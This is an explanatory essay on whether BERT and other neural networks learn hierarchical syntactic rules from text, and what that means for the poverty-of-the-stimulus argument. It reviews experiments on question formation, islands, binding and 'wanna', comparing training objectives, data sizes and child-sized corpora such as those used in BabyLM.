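The two rules give different questions for "The chef who has eaten can cook". The linear rule produces "Has the chef who eaten can cook?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Can the chef who has eaten cook?" If a network never saw such a question in training but forms it correctly, it must have favored the hierarchical rule, even though both rules fit its training examples. This tendency is called an inductive bias.

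In *Can neural networks acquire a structural bias from raw linguistic data?*, Warstadt and Bowman (2020) ran tests of this kind on BERT-large after its normal pretraining. They trained it further on 10,000 generated examples per task to sort sentences into two classes, and repeated each experiment 20 times. A test pair counted as correct only if BERT classified both sentences as the structural rule requires, so random guessing would score 25%.

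| Task | Test pairs classified by the structural rule |
|---|---|
| Which auxiliary a question has moved | Above 99% in all 20 runs |
| Whether "himself" or "themselves" fits the sentence | Median above 92%, but about half in some runs |
| Whether the verb in a relative clause is in the past tense | Median above 99%, with two runs between 75% and 90% |
| Whether a negation permits "any" | Median about 0%, best run 32% |

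The tense task is the most informative because BERT had to learn a new rule for it. Pretraining might already have taught BERT which questions are grammatical, but it would not have taught BERT this arbitrary way of sorting sentences. BERT almost always learned the structural rule.

A rule based on some unnoticed surface feature could produce the same answers by chance. Warstadt and Bowman estimate that if such a rule had a one in four chance of matching the structural rule on each task, it would have a 13/256 chance, or about 5%, of matching on at least three of the four. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that all four ways of classifying a pair are equally likely, neither of which is certain. More importantly, they did not test a BERT without pretraining, so they could not show that the bias came from the text.

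In *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, Petty and Frank (2021) trained small transformers (BERT's type of network) from scratch on four tasks, including question formation. The networks did very well on the kinds of sentence they had seen in training. On questions where the two rules disagree, however, in the median run the network produced the right first word 0.03% of the time and nearly always followed the linear rule. Petty and Frank concluded that transformers succeed on syntax mainly because of huge training sets, not because of a helpful bias in the architecture. Together with the BERT result, this suggested that the bias comes from pretraining.

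### Longer training and different objectives

Two years later, Murty, Sharma and colleagues, including Manning, challenged the negative result in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers* (2023). They pointed out that earlier researchers had stopped training once accuracy on familiar sentence types levelled off. When they trained far past that point, average accuracy on the decisive sentences reached about 80% on tasks where earlier studies had reported less than 20%. Networks of medium depth succeeded most often, while very shallow and very deep ones mostly failed.

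Murty and colleagues also looked for the tree that best approximates each network's computation. These trees were close to the correct syntax trees in all the networks, including those that never learned the hierarchical rule. A network can therefore contain an approximately correct tree and still form questions by the linear rule.

The studies also differed in their training objectives. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) compared five objectives on the same kinds of data. Only ordinary language modelling, which predicts every word from the words before it, led to hierarchical rules on all five tasks. Petty and Frank had trained their networks to produce the output sentence from the input, but not to predict the input itself. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical question rule when trained on language modelling, so the preference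 for hierarchical rules does not depend on the transformer architecture.

This result raises doubts about how much syntax BERT could learn from its main objective, filling in masked words. The most similar objective in the comparison masked the positions where an auxiliary could appear, and none of its five runs fully learned the hierarchical rule for forming questions. Masking random words, as BERT's training does, worked poorly even on sentence types seen in training. But these networks were trained only on artificial sentences from a small grammar, while BERT was trained on billions of words of real text. Warstadt and Bowman's results suggest that this was enough to give BERT a preference for structural rules.

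Ahuja and colleagues suggest that language modelling favours hierarchy because a hierarchical grammar is the simplest account of all the words together, even if the linear rule is simpler for questions alone. They compared grammars by their posterior probability, which is proportional to

(prior probability, higher for smaller grammars) × (probability of the sentences under the grammar)

Transformers learned the hierarchical rule where the hierarchical grammar had the higher posterior probability, and failed to learn it in a case where a flat grammar was more probable. The experiments also showed that a network can contain both rules. One network followed the hierarchical rule 30% of the time. Removing some of its attention heads raised this to 100%, and removing a different set lowered it to 0%.

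The training sentences matter at least as much as the objective. In the standard question data, the network only has to repeat a statement in half the examples. Some of these statements have a clause between the subject and the verb, such as "The chef who has eaten can cook". Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, removed the statements of this kind, and all 50 of their networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all the repeated statements were of this kind, most networks learned it. When the two kinds were mixed, some runs settled completely on either the hierarchical rule or the linear one, and others kept switching between them.

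The same architecture can therefore learn either rule, depending on its objective, its training sentences and even its random starting weights. This supports the claim that the architecture does not build in hierarchy. It also means that "learned from text" is an incomplete explanation, because BERT's designers chose an objective as well as a corpus.

### The poverty of the stimulus

Children form yes/no questions by the hierarchical rule, although they make some errors. Questions that rule out the linear alternative make up less than 0.1% of the sentences adults say to them, according to one count. Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus starts from cases like this. In Warstadt and Bowman's version, it has three premises:

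1. People arrive at grammatical rules either through innate biases or by learning from data.
2. They prefer structural rules to equally simple linear ones.
3. The language that children hear favours neither kind of rule.

The argument's conclusion is that the preference is innate. Most critics attack the third premise, arguing that other constructions can provide indirect evidence that language is hierarchical, even if the decisive questions are rare. BERT seems to support their view, since it acquired a structural preference from a corpus.

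But BERT's corpus was far larger than a child's. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues estimate in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input* that a child hears about 11 million words a year, so BERT's 3.3 billion tokens correspond to about 300 years of listening. The sentences also differ in length, averaging 25 words in Wikipedia but five in a large collection of speech to North American children. Success on BERT's corpus therefore does not refute the premise about what children hear.

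### Training on child-sized corpora

Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues (2023), in *How poor is the stimulus?*, trained transformers and recurrent networks on about 8.5 million words of speech to children. They gave the networks six versions of each test question. Two versions follow from rules that refer only to the main clause's auxiliary: the correct question, and one that copies that auxiliary to the front without removing the original. The transformers chose one of these two only 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from guessing. They most often chose questions like "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", which should begin with "did".

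Yedetore and colleagues think this favours the view that learners need a hierarchical bias, although they accept that another general-purpose learner might succeed. Their corpus was near the low end of what a three-year-old has heard, and it contained only words. Children also have intonation, vision, meaning and social contact, any of which might give clues to structure.

Results on broader tests of grammar are better. The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits its standard entries to 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that many models came close to Llama 2 and to human scores on the grammar benchmark BLiMP, though none reached human level. Models of BERT's type can do well under these limits. A masked language model won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025, according to *Squeezing More from Limited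 Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026). The competition still allows things a child does not get, such as up to ten passes through the same text. The 2026 competition added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

BLiMP covers much grammar that nobody thinks is hard to learn. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, therefore tested four phenomena from the innateness debate itself:

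- Question formation, as in the chef example.
- Islands, the phrases that a question word cannot leave, as in the ungrammatical "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, which allows "The boy said the girl likes herself" but not "himself".
- "Wanna", which is fine in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

They trained left-to-right transformers on mixtures of transcribed speech and simple written text, after removing the sentences that directly show the correct rule. For comparison, they trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from only the four words before it. The table shows the percentage of sentence pairs in which each model preferred the grammatical sentence.

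| Phenomenon | 5-gram, 10 million words | Transformer, 10 million | 5-gram, 50 million | Transformer, 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question formation | 60.7 | 55.7 | 56.9 | 53.8 |
| Islands | 58.3 | 68.2 | 61.4 | 72.2 |
| Binding | 45.3 | 52.8 | 43.1 | 65.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.4 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 84.9 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the transformer was above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, and infer that it had extracted hierarchical regularities from indirect evidence. The 5-gram model's results weaken that inference. That model predicts each word from the previous four and has no hierarchy, yet after 10 million words it did better than the transformer on question formation and equally well on "wanna". With that much data, the transformer had a clear advantage only on islands and binding. After 50 million words, it also led by about 10 points on "wanna", and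 its lead on binding had grown from 7.5 points to 22. On question formation, the transformer did not improve with more data, and at 100 million words, with the direct evidence left in, it was no better than chance.

Children learn most of these rules from less input. Yang's group tried to close this gap by training the network on nested brackets first, pushing its attention to follow dependency trees, and limiting its memory early in training to mimic a young child's. These changes improved the network's grammar in general, but none of them, including the push toward trees, consistently helped with the four phenomena.

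### Do these results matter for linguistics?

The best argument for dismissing BERT as evidence is that it learns from billions of words, while the puzzle is how children learn grammar from so few. When researchers reduce the training data, the networks fall behind, most clearly on the construction Chomsky used. *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* puts the gap in data at two to four orders of magnitude for the representations it studied.

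Even if the networks needed no more data than children, they might still lack human biases. Human languages generally lack rules based on counting positions, and innate constraints would explain why. Warstadt and Bowman point out that a network with human-like biases should struggle to learn some linear rules. The networks in Qin's experiments learned one such rule perfectly when their training sentences encouraged it. Those networks had no pretraining, however, and BERT might resist such rules after its own. Warstadt and Bowman showed that BERT usually prefers structural rules when both kinds fit the data, but they did not show that it has trouble learning linear ones.

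Even if a network succeeded, someone would still have to work out what it had learned and why. Wilcox and colleagues, who take these models seriously as evidence, agree that networks "do not in themselves constitute a theory of linguistic cognition", any more than a human brain does.

The strongest case that neural networks bear on innateness is a modest one. Some versions of the innateness argument hold that no general-purpose learner could get from strings of words to hierarchical rules, and one successful network is enough to refute them, whether or not it learns as children do. A network that succeeded on as much data as a child gets would also set a lower limit on what children could learn from words alone. The results on islands and binding are a start towards that, but those on question formation are not.

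Failures are harder to interpret, because they may reflect the wrong architecture or objective, as Petty and Frank's result partly did, or training on words without the rest of a child's experience. Defenders of innateness can reply that vision, at least, is not essential, since blind children learn language. The order of the training data may also matter. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites a study in which models learned hierarchical rules more readily when their training began with speech to children.
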